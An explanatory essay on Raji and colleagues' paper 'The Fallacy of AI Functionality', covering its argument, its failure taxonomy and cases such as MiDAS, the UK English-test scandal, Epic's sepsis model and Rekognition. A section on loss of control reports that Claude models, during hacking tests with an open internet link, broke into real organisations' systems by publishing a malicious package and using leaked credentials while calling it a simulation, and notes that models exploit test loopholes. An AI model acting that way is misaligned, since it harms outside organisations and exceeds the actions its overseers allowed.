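# The Fallacy of AI Functionality: the argument that many deployed AI systems do not work

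## What the paper argues: AI policy assumes that AI works

*The Fallacy of AI Functionality* argues that many harms critics blame on biased or misused AI happened because somebody bought or built a system that did not work and used it on real people. The paper is by Inioluwa Deborah Raji (University of California, Berkeley), I. Elizabeth Kumar (Brown University), Aaron Horowitz (American Civil Liberties Union) and Andrew Selbst (University of California, Los Angeles). It appeared in June 2022 at the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT) in Seoul, an academic conference on the social effects of algorithms.

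"The Fallacy of AI Functionality" opens with MiDAS, the system Michigan used to look for fraud in unemployment benefit claims. MiDAS falsely flagged over 20,000 cases. One claimant, Brian Russell, had two young children to provide for and had to file for bankruptcy, and the state took two years to clear him. Raji and colleagues first ask whether MiDAS could tell a fraudulent claim from an honest one. This question comes before those that a lawyer might ask about due process, or that a fairness researcher might ask about whether the false accusations fell more heavily on some groups than on others.

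### What it means for a system to work

The paper uses "functionality" to mean, roughly, whether a system does the task that people sell or deploy it to do. It considers three definitions, finds each inadequate, and acknowledges that it has no exact one.

The dictionary definition of functionality is "fitness for a product's intended use", but some intended uses are impossible. A tool for identifying criminal tendencies from a person's face has a clear purpose, yet no engineer could make it fit for that purpose. The fault is in the task itself, and comparing a product with its purpose takes for granted that the task can be done.

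A product can live up to its vendor's claims and still not work, because the vendor chooses the claims and may promise less than the problem requires. For example, a vendor might promise only that its fraud detector will process each case within a second. The detector could do that and still flag the wrong people.

Functionality could also mean meeting the expectations of everyone with a stake in the product. But people expect privacy and fair treatment as well as correct answers, so almost any ethical complaint about AI would then be a complaint about functionality, and the word would be too broad to distinguish one kind of problem from another.

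Raji and colleagues therefore start from failure, using 283 reported incidents to identify ten ways in which systems fail. This approach is reasonable, but it does not draw a line between working and not working. That leaves the cases in the middle undecided, and much of the argument depends on them.

### Where the assumption shows up

"The Fallacy of AI Functionality" argues that people who discuss what AI may do to society assume that deployed systems perform as advertised. The paper calls this the functionality assumption. The "fallacy" in the title is this premise, not an error of formal logic. Hardly anyone states it, but it shows in which questions people ask and which they skip.

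Sellers have obvious reasons not to ask whether their AI works, but critics also fail to ask, more often than Raji and colleagues expected. Raji and colleagues use the term "criti-hype", from the technology scholar Lee Vinsel, for criticism that accepts and spreads sellers' claims in order to raise alarm about them. One example is the criticism of Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that said it could target voters by personality. Critics feared it could steer elections, but it later emerged that its product was "barely better than chance" at giving people the right personality scores.

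The paper then reviews the policy debates of the time, starting with ethics guidelines. A survey of these guidelines by Anna Jobin and colleagues found few that acknowledged AI might not work as advertised. The passages on trust were mostly about how to get the public to trust AI, which makes little sense as an aim if nobody has shown that the systems deserve trust. Raji and colleagues make a similar complaint about the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which in their reading measured trustworthiness largely by people's willingness to use a system.

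Campaigns to "democratize" AI by giving more people and countries the tools and data to build it assume that the resulting systems are worth having. During the COVID-19 pandemic, many people pushed for looser oversight of data sharing so that more experts could build AI tools against the disease. Commentators worried about privacy, security and discrimination, but for some time hardly anyone tested whether the tools were useful.

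Explainability is a more mixed case. Engineers want explanations to find bugs, which is a concern with functionality, but many legal proposals call for explanations to consumers. An explanation that advises a rejected borrower to pay down a credit card and apply again helps only if the model's scores are related to creditworthiness.

On misuse, *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* discusses the fear that large language models would flood the internet with convincing misinformation. It calls the threat credible but criticizes those who raised it for ignoring how limited the models were. Of all the paper's examples, this one has held up worst. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, describes well-documented use of AI-generated content for scams, fraud and blackmail, and growing evidence of AI use in real cyberattacks.

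Fairness research is the clearest example. Much of it tries to balance a model's accuracy against some measure of equal treatment, which makes sense only if the model was accurate to begin with. According to Raji and colleagues, auditors of hiring software mostly check whether it meets the four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb that each group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. Auditors rarely mention checking whether the software picks good workers.

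Suppose that 100 men and 100 women apply, and a tool picks 40 of the men and 36 of the women. The ratio of the selection rates is 0.36 / 0.40 = 0.9, so the tool passes the four-fifths rule. The calculation would be the same if the tool's scores were random numbers. A lottery for 76 places among these 200 people would pass about 80% of the time, and with ten times as many applicants and places it would almost always pass. An employer could buy a tool that scores at random, pass the audit, and turn away good applicants of both sexes for no reason.

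"The Fallacy of AI Functionality" criticizes, among other works, a 2016 law article that one of its own authors, Andrew Selbst, wrote with Solon Barocas. The article argued that US anti-discrimination law would struggle with algorithmic bias, since in many cases a decision based on data mining can be assumed to be at least statistically valid. The paper also acknowledges policies that do consider whether AI works. The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance on AI in medical devices puts heavy weight on performance, and the draft EU AI Act included safety and performance checks before a product reached the market, although the paper argues that the draft was mainly concerned with other issues, such as manipulative systems and social scoring.

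### The argument, premise by premise

Laid out in steps, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. Many AI systems in use do not work.
2. Debate about AI policy mostly presumes that they do.
3. A product that does not work has no benefits to set against its costs.
4. Failure is often easier to measure than ethical harm.
5. So whether a system works is the question to ask first.

Raji and colleagues write that deployed systems "often" do not work and describe a market saturated with dysfunctional products, but their evidence cannot show how common failure is. They selected incidents in which a failure of the technology had caused harm. These incidents show that AI systems fail in many different ways, but they cannot yield a failure rate, because nobody collects the systems that ran without trouble or the failures that no journalist heard about. Later counts have the same limitation. The Federation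 of American Scientists, in *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, reports nine or more documented US wrongful arrests tied to face recognition by March 2026, but calculating an error rate would also require the number of searches. Abandoned pilots are not good evidence of how often deployed systems fail either. Webb (2026), in *Why do so many AI tools end up in the AI graveyard?*, reports that many AI tools never get past the pilot stage, but buyers dropped those tools after trying them, unlike MiDAS, which went into full use.

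The claim that policy debate assumes AI works rests partly on what documents leave out. A guideline that omits performance may reflect that assumption, or its drafters may have thought the point too obvious to write down. Some critics clearly never held the assumption. An article in The Conversation, published before the paper, described face surveillance as often going wrong but "bad even when it works". In *The real dangers of facial recognition*, the sociologist Antonio Casilli called the technology a scam that does not work but still threatens freedom. He cited Moscow, where police officers were illegally selling camera footage and a buyer could have a face matched against it for about $470, despite the low accuracy. The paper's criticism is strongest where people would act differently if they dropped the assumption, as with hiring audits.

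The argument gets its force from the step about costs and benefits, which is the weakest of the five. That step holds for systems that do nothing useful, such as the random hiring tool, but most systems do something useful. A hypothetical fraud detector might examine 100,000 claims, of which 2,000 are fraudulent, and catch 1,800 of the frauds while wrongly flagging 3% of the honest claims, or 2,940. It would find 90% of the frauds, but 62% of the people it flagged would be innocent. Perhaps this system works if a flag leads a clerk to make a phone call, but surely not if it triggers an automatic demand for repayment. Either way, somebody has to weigh the costs against the benefits, which the argument was supposed to make unnecessary.

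Dave Karpf, in a newsletter essay on the 2023 open letter that called for a pause in AI development, proposes that an automated system should at least make fewer errors than whatever it replaces. This standard helps, but it too is a comparison, and it treats all errors as equally bad. In practice, even a useless system may be adopted. New York's transit authority ran a pilot of facial recognition with a reported error rate of 100% and went ahead with the programme, presumably because somebody there saw a benefit.

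Raji and colleagues concede that standards of accuracy are open to dispute and depend on who sets them, but they think performance is often easier to measure than ethical harm. That may often be true, but in the hiring example fairness is easier to check. The fairness check takes one division, while finding out whether the tool picks good workers takes months of data on how people perform in the job, ideally including some whom the tool rejected. Laboratory test scores are a poor substitute. Facial recognition benchmarks, for example, rely on clear, static images, while surveillance footage is variable and often degraded, as an article in Tech Policy Press explains. Bengio and colleagues report that general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks, have become harder to check before release because they now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the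 tests.

Whether the conclusion holds depends largely on what "first" means. If it means first in order, the conclusion survives most of these objections. A hospital or a benefits office should find out whether a tool works before it asks other questions, and sometimes it won't need to ask them. If "first" means most important, critics of surveillance have good grounds to object. The Tenth Amendment Center, a US advocacy group, warns against relying on inaccuracy to argue against facial recognition, because that argument will fail once the technology improves, and a perfectly accurate system would still threaten privacy. Even as a rule about order, the conclusion doesn't always hold, because someone who would ban live face tracking in public at any level of accuracy has no reason to wait for test results.

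One of Karpf's students wanted to show that the data-analysis company Palantir was evil because its products helped drones and police find their targets, and also that the products worked badly. Karpf kept pressing the student to say which it was, since these are different criticisms. Someone can hold both about different products or different uses, but they call for different remedies. Better engineering answers only the criticism that the products work badly.

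### Loss of control

The paper extends its argument even to the fear that an AI agent could become so intelligent that people lose control of it. Raji and colleagues call such concerns "extremely premature". They write that worrying about badly chosen objectives presumes an industry that can get AI to carry out any clearly stated objective. For AI to be dangerous because it works too well, they argue, "it is a necessary precondition that it works at all".

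That sentence conflates two senses of "work". A system can work by being capable of difficult things, or by doing what its makers meant it to do. Loss of control, as safety researchers usually describe it, requires a system that works in the first sense but not the second. An AI system that pursues the wrong aim with great skill is unfit for its intended use and does not do what its vendor promised or what anyone expected, so it fails under all three definitions that the paper considers.

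A much-cited 2016 survey by Dario Amodei and colleagues had already described functionality failures without using the term. It defined an accident as a case where a designer had a task in mind and the system built for it "produced harmful and unexpected results". Raji and Dobbe (2024) quote this definition in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* and match three problems from the survey with real cases. One case is the Uber test car that killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. The software did not identify her as a pedestrian, but federal investigators blamed Uber's "inadequate safety culture". Managers could review the test drivers' behaviour but rarely did. Raji and Dobbe conclude that safety research neglects ordinary mistakes of engineering and organisation. This criticism of where the field looks for failures is much easier to defend than the one about prematurity.

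Bengio and colleagues class both loss of control and unreliability as malfunctions, which fits this reading. Some loss-of-control scenarios also don't require a highly capable AI. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that people can lose control without any AI gaining it, if AI causes enough disruption. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) applies methods from system-safety engineering to cases where a control system with an AI component failed, looking for features that might also contribute to a wider loss of control.

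A year later, at the next FAccT, safety researchers discussed the paper in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023), which is about systems that pursue goals over long periods with little instruction or supervision. They agree that one should not over-hype models by ignoring their failures, but add that it is just as important not to understate what models can do. They then consider an objection drawn from Raji and colleagues, that the frequent failures of deployed AI will put buyers off more autonomous systems. They think this barrier is weak because hype is strong, investments are huge, and companies have kept deploying systems despite repeated failures. This seems right. Raji and colleagues' evidence that buyers adopt systems that don't work is also a reason not to count on buyers to wait until AI agents are safe.

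In 2022, it was fair to describe the technology as "far from being realized." The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) still classed loss-of-control scenarios as hypothetical because current systems did not exhibit them. By February 2026, Bengio and colleagues saw early signs of the relevant capabilities, but not at levels that would enable loss of control. They define loss of control as AI operating outside anyone's control, with control extremely costly or impossible to regain. They noted that experts disagree widely about how likely this is, and that AI agents reliably failed on longer tasks.

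That last point was soon out of date. On July 30, 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed that Claude had broken into the systems of real organisations in three cases during tests of its hacking skills. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) added a fourth case. The runs took about 10 to 34 hours of active work. In each test, Claude had to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a fictional target. It was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

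The case that worries Anthropic most involved Claude Mythos 5. The model found an email provider that would let it register an account, published a malicious package on the public site from which most Python software is installed, and then used credentials leaked from one of the 15 systems that installed the package to get into a security company's database. In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly described all this as a simulation. In July Anthropic more or less accepted that account and described the incidents as closer to operational failures, but it withdrew the explanation in September. When researchers replayed the run from various points, with the evidence edited to make it clearer that the systems were real, the model mostly continued and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now describes the behavior as biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the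 evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and as recklessness in pursuit of the task.

These incidents were not loss of control as Bengio and colleagues define it. The models kept to the exercise they had been set, and Anthropic found no attempt to hide anything or coordinate with other agents. Anthropic also believes they would not have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. A wrong network setting is the sort of mundane engineering mistake that Raji and Dobbe want safety researchers to study. But the incidents are hard to classify as either AI that works too well or AI that does not work, because the models needed skill to cause the harm and also failed to do what the testers meant. Anyone who waited until AI "works at all" to think about such systems would have started too late.

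Suspicions of criti-hype persist. Constellation Research asks in the title of *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* whether the July disclosure was a real worry or marketing, and one of the firm's analysts joked that Anthropic was boasting of having hacked more companies than OpenAI. A company can benefit from a reputation for dangerously good products, but Anthropic has published the Mythos 5 transcript and signed an agreement with METR, an outside evaluator, for an independent investigation. Some of the evidence also comes from outside Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute reported on August 4 that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's own tests, in which the testers had deliberately given the model internet access.

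## Tasks that cannot be done and systems built badly

The evidence for the many ways in which AI fails is a taxonomy that Raji and colleagues built from AIAAIC, a spreadsheet of AI incidents and controversies crowdsourced from journalism professionals. It held over 800 cases. They kept a case if somebody had described the technology as AI, machine learning or data-driven, and if the reported harm came from a failure of the technology itself. That left the 283 cases, which date from 2012 to 2021. They tagged each one with a cause of failure, met to merge and regroup the tags, and went back to tagging. They ended up with ten categories in four families:

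| Family | Category | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible tasks | Conceptually impossible | Nothing in the data could plausibly reveal the target |
| | Practically impossible | The data that the task needs do not exist, or developers cannot get them |
| Engineering failures | Design failures | The specification suits the task badly, for example in which errors it tolerates |
| | Implementation failures | Developers carry out a reasonable plan badly, with poor data or too little testing |
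| | Missing safety features | Engineers could foresee an error but put nothing in place to stop it doing harm |
| Post-deployment failures | Robustness issues | Real conditions differ from those in development |
| | Failure under adversarial attacks | Somebody deliberately makes the system fail |
| | Unanticipated interactions | People use the system in ways its designers did not plan for |
| Communication failures | Falsified or overstated capabilities | Sellers or researchers make untrue claims |
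| | Misrepresented capabilities | Sellers market a product for a purpose it cannot reliably serve |

To illustrate the categories, Raji and colleagues then picked well-known cases from the press and the research literature. They don't say how many cases fall in each category, so impossible tasks could make up half of the 283 cases or only a handful. They also don't report how often the people tagging the cases agreed, and the categories are so close that two people could easily classify the same case differently. These omissions matter little if the aim is to show variety, but they matter a good deal to a regulator who wants to know which kind of failure to tackle first.

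### Impossible tasks

A task is conceptually impossible if there is no plausible connection between the data and what the system is supposed to predict. The main example is inferring criminality from a person's face. In 2020, researchers at Harrisburg University announced a paper in which they claimed to do this "with no racial bias", and many people in machine learning objected. The Coalition for Critical Technology argued in an open letter that appearance could be related to "criminality" only because the category itself is biased.

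If that is right, even a good test score would not show that such a system works. Suppose police and courts treat people with certain faces more harshly. A program trained on photographs of convicts and other people could then pick out the convicts fairly often, even in new photographs, but it would have learned whom the courts convict rather than who commits crimes.

*A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston, Kawakami and colleagues, 2022) makes a similar point with concepts from the social sciences. It argues that predicting criminality from faces lacks "face validity", meaning that it does not even appear to measure what it is supposed to. Face validity is a weak requirement, so failing it is enough to reject a measure, but passing it proves very little. The paper also argues that if a model is not valid, it is hard even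 to assess whether it is fair, which supports the view that people should ask whether a system works before they ask about its ethics.

Other tasks make sense but are practically impossible because nobody has the data. Raji and colleagues say that many predictive policing tools arguably fall into this category. Developers would need accurate records of crime to predict where crimes will happen or who will commit them, but police have records only of crimes that somebody reported or an officer noticed. Some victims are less likely than others to call the police, officers find more crime where they patrol more, and some departments collected their data during periods of unlawful policing.

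The same gap between actual and recorded crime makes predictive policing tools hard to test. If a tool predicts burglaries on a street and the police then record some, the prediction may have been right, or the extra patrols may have found burglaries that would otherwise have gone unrecorded. A developer can measure accuracy only against recorded crime, the measure that critics reject. Their objection is stronger for drug offences, most of which never reach the police, than for murders, most of which do. Calling predictive policing as a whole "practically impossible" therefore seems too sweeping.

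The other example is Watson, the AI system that IBM sold to hospitals as an aid to cancer care. In one project, IBM used synthetic patients instead of real ones, and Watson produced "unsafe and incorrect" treatment recommendations. In another, with the MD Anderson cancer center, it did poorly at extracting information from leukemia records, such as the timeline of a patient's therapy, because doctors' notes are fragmented and often mix up such details. MD Anderson cancelled its contracts after years of work and $62 million had produced no results.

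Raji and colleagues put much of the blame on American health records, which are often incomplete, miscoded and geared to billing. They add that a task can be practically impossible for some developers but not others. This is hard to reconcile with their description of impossible tasks as ones where no AI "can ever possibly work". If a hospital with complete records could train a useful cancer adviser, then IBM had bad data and a hard problem, not an impossible one, and somebody else might reasonably try again.

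### Telling an impossible task from a hard one

One product's failure is weak evidence that a task is impossible, since the vendor may have built the product badly. The evidence is stronger when very different methods all reach about the same low accuracy. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) collect evidence of this kind in *Against Predictive Optimization*. They use "predictive optimization" to mean using machine learning to predict something about a person's future, then making a decision about that person based on the prediction. They reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages, found 47 potential examples, and studied eight closely, including tools for hiring and lending.

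Wang and colleagues' best evidence on the limits of prediction concerns COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. They cite an experiment by Dressel and Farid in which people with little or no expertise in criminal justice predicted reoffending about as accurately as COMPAS did. A simple model that used two facts about each defendant nearly matched COMPAS, which had access to 137. If the other 135 facts add almost nothing, one more probably won't help much either. Much of what decides whether someone reoffends may not be in any file. Wang and colleagues point out that people sometimes commit crimes on the spur of the moment.

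This is evidence of a ceiling on accuracy, but a tool with low accuracy may still be of some use. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how much accuracy is enough, and conclude that such systems should count as illegitimate by default and that developers should have to justify them before anyone uses them. This position is easier to defend than a claim of impossibility, because critics don't have to prove that nobody could ever build a working version. But it doesn't cover all of predictive policing. Wang and colleagues exclude tools such as PredPol, which tell police where to patrol, because the resulting decisions are about places rather than individuals.

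They also write that developers can rarely observe the outcome they care about, so what the model predicts nearly always differs from it somewhat. If any mismatch made a task impossible, hardly any prediction about people would be possible, so the size of the mismatch is what matters. To assess it, Coston and colleagues suggest that developers ask what they would want to know from an oracle who could see the future, and then compare this with the outcomes in their data.

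Staff who screen calls to a child-abuse hotline would ask an oracle whether the child will suffer harm or neglect in the next year. The data may only show whether someone called the hotline about the child again. People sometimes report children who are safe and fail to report children who are in danger. They also report poorer families and families of color more often than other families at the same level of risk. A team can work through these problems before it builds anything. Doing so won't prove that the task is impossible, but it may well persuade the team to drop it.

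### Design failures: the English-test case

Engineering failures occur on tasks that a better system could have done. Raji and colleagues illustrate design failures with an English test that the UK accepted for student visas. In February 2014, the BBC programme Panorama showed stand-ins taking the test for candidates. Educational Testing Service (ETS), the American organisation behind the test, then searched its recordings for voices that appeared under more than one name. Of about 58,000 tests taken in the UK, it classed 58% as "invalid", meaning it saw clear evidence of a stand-in, and 39% as "questionable". The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, revoked the visas of people with invalid results.

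Raji and colleagues write that experts' estimates of the error rate ranged from 1% to 30%. A 30% error rate would mean that about 10,000 of the 33,663 invalid results were false accusations, but the 30% is an upper estimate for human checkers alone. According to the National Audit Office's *Investigation into the response to cheating in English language tests* (2019), ETS first used software to look for matching voices, and then two trained listeners checked each match. The listeners rejected 42% of the matches. An expert working for the National Union of Students suggested that the software might get between 1% and 20% of recordings wrong, and that human checkers typically make errors in up to 30% of cases.

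An innocent candidate would be accused only if there were errors at both stages. Multiplying the two upper figures gives 0.20 × 0.30 = 6% of the invalid results, or 2,020, which is presumably how the expert reached an estimate of up to 2,000 people. The Home Office's own expert put the figure at less than 1%, or fewer than about 350 cases.

Both estimates are shaky because neither expert knew which software ETS had used or how well its listeners performed, and ETS had not run a pilot or a control group for this test. Multiplying the rates also assumes that the software and the listeners make mistakes independently, although a bad recording could cause both to err. The students' expert heard only a small number of recordings, but half were too poor for voice analysis.

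Courts have since sided with the Home Office. In *DK and RK* (2022), the Upper Tribunal heard false-positive estimates of 1% and perhaps 3%, and described the process as "not shown to have been generally inaccurate". The Upper Tribunal (2024) upheld the evidence again, and the Home Office's guidance for caseworkers, *Educational Testing Service (ETS)* (2026), still relies on it. However, the BBC's *The English test that ruined thousands of lives* (2022) raised new doubts.

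There was clearly fraud on a huge scale. By 2019, courts had convicted 25 people for their part in it, and about 92% of the invalid tests had the scores of fluent English speakers. So the number of flagged tests alone doesn't show that the system was broken. But the National Audit Office found about 100 invalid speaking tests with scores below the level that students needed, and it is hard to see why anyone would pay a stand-in who spoke poor English.

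It is doubtful that this was a design failure. Raji and colleagues admit they can't be sure that ETS's software favoured catching cheats over protecting the innocent, and the listeners gave many candidates the benefit of the doubt. The Home Office's mistakes are easier to document. For two years it revoked visas without any expert assurance about the voice evidence. It sent five officials to the US to look at the process, but none had expertise in the technology. Some of the accused could appeal only from abroad until the courts ruled in December 2017 that this did not protect their rights.

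By March 2019, tribunals had heard about 12,500 appeals from people with invalid or questionable results, and the appellants had won about 3,600, mostly on human rights grounds. The Home Office analysed its reasons for losing only in the first 385 cases. In 17% of these the appellants proved their innocence, and in another 57% the Home Office failed to prove cheating. An error rate can't be calculated from these numbers, since people with a good case were presumably more likely to appeal. But the numbers do show that innocent people needed a proper hearing, even if the process was accurate 99% of the time.

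A later failure in English testing is much easier to recognise. Problems with an automated system led to nearly 100,000 tests being marked incorrectly, according to Times Higher Education's *IELTS fined £875,000 over marking failures* (2026).

### Implementation failures: Idaho and Epic

In 2011, Idaho tried to build a formula to set limits on Medicaid assistance, a form of public health coverage, for people with intellectual and developmental disabilities. Some people's allowances suddenly fell sharply. When the American Civil Liberties Union of Idaho asked how the state had calculated them, officials said the method was a trade secret, and the state disclosed the formula only after a lawsuit. The state had based it on historical records but had thrown out two thirds of them because of data entry errors and entries that made no sense.

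Throwing out bad records is normal, but when two thirds are bad, the remaining records probably contain errors that are harder to spot, and people with usable records may have different needs from everyone else. Raji and colleagues count this as an implementation failure because the team chose to use a dataset with such serious problems.

Too little testing is another form of bad implementation, and medicine has many examples. Raji and colleagues cite a review by Nagendran and colleagues of studies that compared image-reading AI with doctors. The review found only 10 randomised trials and 81 non-randomised studies. The non-randomised studies compared the AI with a median of four experts, and over 90% of these studies did not give full access to their data and code.

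In 2017, Epic, a large American health software company, released a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening condition. Hundreds of hospitals later used it. According to Wang and colleagues, Epic claimed an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83. AUC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher risk score than one without it, so random guessing would score 0.5. In 2021, Wong and colleagues published an external validation, a test on patients from outside the setting where Epic had developed the model, and found an AUC of 0.63.

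*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) reports two more figures from this study. The model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, although it raised alerts for 18% of all hospitalised patients. Alerts for a random 18% of patients would have caught about 18% of the sepsis cases. The model caught 33%, which is less than twice as many. If 7 in every 100 patients had sepsis, only about two of the 18 alerts per 100 patients would be for someone with sepsis, and doctors would probably start to ignore the alerts. After the study and a series of news reports, Epic stopped selling this one-size-fits-all version.

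Wang and colleagues discuss Epic's sepsis model when they cover the limits of prediction, while Raji and colleagues treat it as a case of too little testing. Later evidence favours the second explanation. Liu and colleagues report that some other machine-learning warning systems for sepsis led to more treatment and performed well at a second location. Deaths fell after yet another system was introduced, though a before-and-after comparison can't show that the system was the cause. Predicting sepsis is evidently hard but possible, and hospitals would have been wrong to give up on it because of Epic's model.

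### Missing safety features

Some errors are easy to predict but very hard to eliminate, so engineers need to make sure that these errors do no harm. Nest Labs sold a smoke and carbon monoxide detector that people could silence by waving at it. In testing, the company found that other movements could sometimes switch it off by accident, and it recalled the product in 2014. No sensor can recognise a wave perfectly. For Raji and colleagues, the failure was that nothing prevented an accidental wave from turning off the alarm.

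Raji and colleagues say the same about Uber's fatal crash in Arizona and a fatal Tesla crash in which the car failed to recognise a truck. Both cars plainly had engineering faults, but they were still being tested, so such mistakes were to be expected. US crash investigators therefore emphasised missing safeguards, such as remote monitoring of drivers and an alert when they take their hands off the wheel. Raji and colleagues consider the lack of these safeguards a more serious hazard than the engineering faults, which seems right for a product being tested on public roads.

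An appeals process is also a safety feature, so Idaho belongs in this category too. The people who reviewed appeals against the Medicaid formula thought they had neither the authority nor the expertise to question its results. Analysts needed to rebuild the formula with better data, and officials needed to give reviewers the power to overrule it. Neither fix would have solved the other problem. The overlap between categories would be a problem only for someone who wanted to count failures by type. Here it may even help, because the two categories cover problems that different people need to fix.

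The overlap causes more trouble with Watson, which Raji and colleagues list under both practically impossible tasks and misrepresented capabilities. They write that it may have been fully capable of some specific, helpful tasks. If the task is practically impossible, a hospital should cancel the project. If the main problem is misrepresentation, the hospital could keep Watson for the narrower jobs it does well, and IBM would have to change its sales pitch.

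## Failures after release, false claims, and what the taxonomy leaves out

Some systems fail only after release, when they meet conditions, attackers or users that their developers did not plan for. One well-documented cause is a lack of robustness, meaning a system stops working well when conditions change. Raji and colleagues cite work by Taori and colleagues on models that recognise objects in photographs. Developers often test these models on artificially distorted images, but robustness to such distortions did not make the models robust to real changes, such as different lighting or an object in an unusual pose.

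### Robustness: what Google advised for a seizure

In one alarming example, someone searched Google for what to do when a person has a seizure, and Google showed a list that included holding the person down and putting something in their mouth. The list came from a University of Utah Health page, which had said not to do these things. Raji and colleagues blame a language model in Google's search engine that could not handle negation.

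Google was not alone in this. *NevIR* (2023) tested search systems on 2,556 pairs of documents that differ only in a crucial negation, and nearly all the systems ignored it. If Google's system had the same weakness, "lack of robustness" is a doubtful label, because conditions had not changed. Medical pages often list things to avoid, and Google could have tested its system on such lists before release. Too little testing, which the taxonomy treats as an engineering failure, seems a better description.

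In 2025, researchers were still working on the problem of search engines overlooking the word "not". *Reproducing NevIR* (van den Elsen, Barkhof and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with a question about epinephrine, an emergency drug for severe allergic reactions, which someone could misuse if a search engine made this mistake.

Google's AI-written answers now appear above the results for most health questions. For *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), researchers submitted questions from HealthBench, a medical test set, and Google returned an AI overview for 3,481 of 3,610, or 96%. People's actual searches may differ from these questions. *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (2025) reports that 89% of the overviews for searches about baby care and pregnancy contained no warning cue, such as advice to consult a doctor. The figure was 93% for featured snippets, which are extracts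 from web pages, like the one about seizures. Readers have one less reason to check an answer that lacks a warning, although the lack of one is not itself an error.

### Attackers and unsuitable photos

Researchers have fooled facial recognition with 3D-printed masks and with makeup designed by software. Raji and colleagues mention Catherine Olsson's objection that some research of this kind has no believable threat model because the researchers do not consider what real attackers are likely to do. Someone who wants to get past a face scanner may find it easier to follow an employee through the door. The objection also applies to the mask example, which shows that the scanners had a weakness but not that anyone was harmed.

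Users can also make a system fail without meaning to. Face recognition works much worse with poor photos, but Las Vegas police used "non-suitable" photos in almost half of their face searches in one year, according to documents obtained by the news site Motherboard. Other police departments uploaded sketches and pictures of celebrities.

Raji and colleagues class this as an unanticipated interaction, but the records had a label for bad photos, so someone had evidently anticipated them. The case looks more like a missing safety feature, as with the Nest smoke detector. Raji and colleagues themselves argue that designers can prevent misuse with instructions, warnings or error messages, and that a system without them does not function properly. If officers in Las Vegas already knew the photos were poor, a warning might not have helped, but software that refused to search with them would have.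 The figure counts bad photos, not bad matches, so it can't show how many people the police wrongly identified.

### False and overstated claims

The start-up ScaleFactor raised $100 million in a year by promising AI that could replace small businesses' accountants. Former employees told Forbes that dozens of accountants, in Austin and the Philippines, did most of the work by hand. Some customers received books full of errors and had to hire accountants again.

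Investors plainly did not get what ScaleFactor had described. The case is less clear for customers, because a small business needs correct books and may not care who or what produces them. Raji and colleagues accept that hidden human labour does not in itself make a product unsafe. If people did most of the bookkeeping, they presumably also made many of the mistakes, so the company's failure was hardly a failure of AI.

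In 2018, Microsoft announced that its software translated Chinese into English as accurately as people did. Two groups of outside researchers soon showed that the software fell short when evaluators looked at whole documents or neighbouring sentences, and when they compared it with expert translators. A translated sentence can look fine by itself but be wrong in context. Chinese often leaves out the subject of a sentence, for example, so a translator may have to work out from earlier sentences whether to write "he", "she" or "they".

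Raji and colleagues describe such evaluations as "deceptively constructed". The phrase implies an intention to mislead, which the rebuttals don't establish, since researchers at the time commonly judged translations one sentence at a time. Microsoft is harder to excuse for still displaying the claim in its press material years after researchers had refuted it.

### Rekognition and the default threshold

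Amazon sold its face recognition product, Rekognition, to police. In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Northern California used it to compare members of the US Congress with a database of mugshots. Rekognition falsely matched 28 members, about 5% of Congress, and a disproportionate share of them were people of color.

Rekognition gives each pair of faces a confidence score and reports a match if the score is above a threshold. The ACLU had left the threshold at its default of 80%. Amazon replied that police should set it at 95% or 99%. A higher threshold produces fewer false matches but misses more true ones.

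The threshold matters so much because a search compares one face with every photo in the database. If a face has a one-in-a-million chance of falsely matching any given mugshot, a search of 50,000 mugshots has about a 5% chance of producing at least one false match, similar to the rate in the ACLU's test. A product can therefore be almost perfect at comparing two photos and still regularly point police to innocent people.

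The ACLU's test is weak evidence about Rekognition's accuracy at a 99% threshold, so Amazon may have been right that the product worked well at that setting. But Raji and colleagues cite a timeline showing that Amazon's blog posts and other promotions used thresholds of 80% or 85%. Amazon's advice to raise the threshold was in manuals that users did not read, and at least one police client said it did not know it needed to change the default. So the charge that Amazon misrepresented the product holds up even if its technical defence is correct.

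Governments also oversell systems. Indiana's governor kept an automated welfare system, part of a $1.4 billion contract, even though application denials rose by 54%. Some of the extra denials may have been correct, so this figure isn't an error rate, but such a large rise called for an investigation. In Columbus, Ohio, a celebrated project with self-driving shuttles did little for the low-income Linden neighborhood, where people without a bank account, credit card or data plan could not use the transport apps. This was a serious failure of planning, but the software may have done what its developers intended. To count it as a functionality failure, Raji and colleagues have to use "meeting stakeholder expectations", the definition they had rejected as too broad.

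### From functionality to reliability

In May 2024, the interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* reprinted the whole taxonomy and applied it to general-purpose AI. Raji was one of the report's writers, so this was not an independent endorsement.

The category of impossible tasks was the hardest part of the taxonomy to apply. According to the interim report, it can be hard to say definitively what is impossible. For example, large language models once could not account for events after their training, but developers largely got around this by letting them retrieve information from databases.

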